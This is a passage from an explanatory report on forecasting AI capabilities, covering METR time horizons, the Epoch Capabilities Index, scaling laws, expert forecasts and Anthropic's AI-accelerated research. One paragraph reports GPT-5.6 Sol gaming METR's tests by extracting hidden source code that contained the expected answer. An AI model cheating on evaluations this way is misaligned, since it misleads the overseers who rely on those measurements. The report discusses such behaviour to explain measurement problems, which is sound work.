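A nearly saturated test can also make progress seem to accelerate. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed at 12-hour tasks half the time, double the estimate for the previous leader two months earlier. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. The apparent leap could have been a statistical artefact.

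### Combining benchmarks in one index

The research organisation Epoch AI gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles comparing pupils who sat different exams with some overlap. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, then finds the values that best fit

expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

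where a is a number for each benchmark that determines how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so the series can continue after the old test saturates.

According to the same Russian article, Epoch puts frontier progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points equal one doubling of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. By that rule, task length doubles about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4.

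On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. But Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

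The data may also fit a less dramatic account. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the graph several ways and found that a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched it quite well. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

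These disagreements greatly affect a long forecast. If models gain 14 points a year and every five points doubles the length of task they can handle, that length would grow about 340-fold in three years. At 1.9 times that rate, it would grow about 64,000-fold.

Using an index also means assuming that one number describes a model's abilities well enough. The results on ACED cast doubt on this for causal work, since the models that answered causal questions best were not the best at repairs. Even a perfect forecast of the ECI would not show when models will master both.

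### Predicting from computing power

Developers have long used scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Testing such a law directly requires training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. An observational scaling law avoids this expense by using models that others have already released. The forecaster reduces their many benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities, estimates how each ability grows with the logarithm of computing power in each family of models, and fits an S-curve that predicts performance on the task of interest from those abilities.

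As an invented example, suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a correct causal analysis. A model that is right half the time has log-odds of 0, and one that is right 99% of the time has log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. Going from 50% to 99% would take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or about 40,000 times as much computing power.

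Forecasting from training compute assumes that training methods keep turning compute into ability at a predictable rate. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence against relying on this assumption. It says that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a forecast from training compute alone would have missed it. A forecaster also needs to know how much compute a model used, which leading developers often keep secret.

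### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It estimates how long each task in its test suite takes a skilled person, runs an AI agent on it six times, and fits a logistic curve to show how the probability of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

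Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the kind of task:

| What the estimate covers | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | about 210 days |
| 2024 | about 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days |
| METR's updated tests, November 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) |
| Answers without written reasoning, since 2019 | about a year |

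The first three figures come from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The last comes from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which found that models such as GPT-5.5 have a horizon of only about three minutes when they must answer at once. Two abilities of the same model can improve at very different speeds. This is a good reason not to assume that causal reasoning improves as fast as skill at software tasks.

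METR has had to keep adding harder tasks. In January 2026, its Time Horizon 1.1 update enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only five tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls horizons above that length unreliable on this suite.

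The next problem was cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its usual agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). The model's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The figure of 3.6 months and the horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra come from press reports of this update, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

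The doubling time seems more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling, that would move a predicted date by only about five months. However, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

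Other critics object to the measure itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, questions measuring difficulty by human time and setting the standard at 50% success. The 50% standard matters most here, because no hospital would leave an agent unsupervised if half its analyses were wrong.

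### From half the time to 99% of the time

The same method can roughly estimate how far 99% reliability lags behind 50%. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* lists a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The model's 80% horizon on that suite was 27 minutes.

An 80% success rate has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, compared with 0 at 50%. Task length falls from 289 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%, which is 3.42 halvings, so each halving adds 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405 to the log-odds. Reaching 99%, or log-odds of 4.595, takes 4.595 / 0.405 = 11.3 halvings, which shortens the task from 289 minutes to about 7 seconds.

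If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon will reach 289 minutes after 11.3 doublings, or about 45 months, around August 2029.

| Success rate | Longest task at that rate, November 2025 | Months until 289-minute tasks reach that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 14 |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 22 |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 45 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 seconds | 68 |

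In the earlier example, review stopped being worth its cost when the error rate fell to 4.5% for $100,000 errors and 0.045% for $10 million errors. Reaching those rates would take 30 and 76 months, respectively.

The calculation is no longer meaningful in the last row of the table, since no software task takes a person a tenth of a second. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tests wrongly rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

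Repeating the calculation for other models gives very different answers. The GPT-5 figures below come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% horizon for Mythos is from Naam, and its 50% horizon is the lower limit that METR reported.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon | Months from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 33 |
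| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 45 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | at least 16 hours | 4 hours | 10 minutes, if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | 27 |

By this calculation, Opus 4.5 was less reliable than GPT-5 on very short tasks, although it could handle tasks twice as long. Mythos then improved the 99% horizon almost ninetyfold within months. Neither result is believable as a measurement, because small errors in the 80% horizon become much larger ones when a forecaster extends the curve to 99%. For example, if the true 50% horizon for Mythos were 32 hours, its implied 99% horizon would be 2 minutes instead of 10.

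The assumption that the curve keeps its shape is also uncertain. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. But nobody has measured the 99% trend, and if developers remove rare errors more slowly than common ones, the wait will be longer. The wait also depends on the doubling time, falling from 45 months to 41 if horizons double every 3.6 months and rising to 79 if they double every seven.

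A success rate also gives little information about which tasks fail. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent might therefore become reliable at some kinds of causal analysis years before others. A hospital would learn more from an error rate for each kind of analysis than from a single horizon.

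### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He uses data that Google and OpenAI have published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

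Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. Its human testers are skilled but new to each task, and someone who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The staff's choice of tasks may also explain some of the gap, since people tend to give new tools the work they find hardest to finish themselves.

A forecast depends most on whether the gap is constant. If it is, a factor of 33 to 41 amounts to a little over five doublings, so at four months per doubling, ordinary work would lag the benchmark by less than two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the gap is growing, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast will not correct for it. Four months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, are not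 enough to settle this.

METR's November update also suggests that models do better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new tests of AI systems produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It adds that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

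Causal work includes both kinds of task. Developers can train models on any number of simulated cases with known answers, but they can't do the same with real studies. Scores on simulated data will therefore probably improve sooner than performance on real studies.

### Asking experts and forecasters

Another method is to ask people. Researchers can survey a panel of specialists for a probability or a date and report the median answer. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can give a probability and revise it as news arrives, and the site combines the answers. Platforms score the forecasts, often with a measure such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

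Both methods can account for evidence that no curve includes, such as a new law or a chip shortage. Both rely on the assumptions that the people making the forecasts know something useful about the question and that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The second assumption is hard to test because a forecast for 2035 cannot be scored until then.

So far, experts have tended to underestimate how fast benchmark scores would rise. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in its surveys of AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records. METR's staff have made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, one of them wrote in 2026 that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. By November, press reports put the length of tasks that agents fail half the time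 at about a working week.

Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter on tdo's post interpreted the curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos reached that in early 2026, a few months late.

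The same forecaster can be wrong in both directions. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt later expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. This record does not support a simple rule such as moving every expert's date forward by a year. The rule has even less support for real work, where Naam's figures suggest that forecasters who extended benchmark trends were too optimistic.

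Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, as saying that an "intelligence explosion" now seems likely in 2027 after all. Thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones notes that many premises of such forecasts are still hotly contested. These revisions rest partly on the same redacted report, so they should count for less than the same number of independent judgments.

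### What a forecast for causal work would need

None of the forecasts above is about causal reasoning itself. The closest are those about automating AI research, because researchers have to design experiments and work out why a change helped. But a computer can run thousands of AI experiments and measure the results exactly, while hospitals can run few experiments and often lack the records they need.

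A crude forecast for the question about ACED assumes that the odds of success grow as fast as those for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score would then rise from 43% to 90% in about 17 months, well before the end of 2028. However, two of ACED's nine equally common types of system need two separate repairs, which even the best models almost never manage. An agent that solved every system of the other seven types and none of these would score 78%. Reaching 90% therefore depends on a skill that models have hardly begun to show, and a curve fitted to the overall score would not account for this. Forecasters also can't extrapolate from the scores on those two types alone, because they are still near zero.

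When scores are already high, the tests are too small to confirm a forecast. On CausalDS's realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra was right about abstention 95.8% of the time, up from 72.5% for GPT-5.5. A similar improvement in the next model would bring the score above 99%. But the 95.8% comes from only 48 attempts, and even if all 48 were independent and correct, the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

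A better forecast would start with a larger private set of causal problems, including real studies with planted errors. Researchers would run every major model of the past few years on it with the same software and report each type of error separately. For the first question, the results would provide a trend free of contamination and show which errors are disappearing. Answering the second would still require audits of real analyses by people who know how the data were produced. Trends in scores cannot answer the third, because a hospital board could keep human review for an agent that never makes a mistake, or drop it for one that often does.
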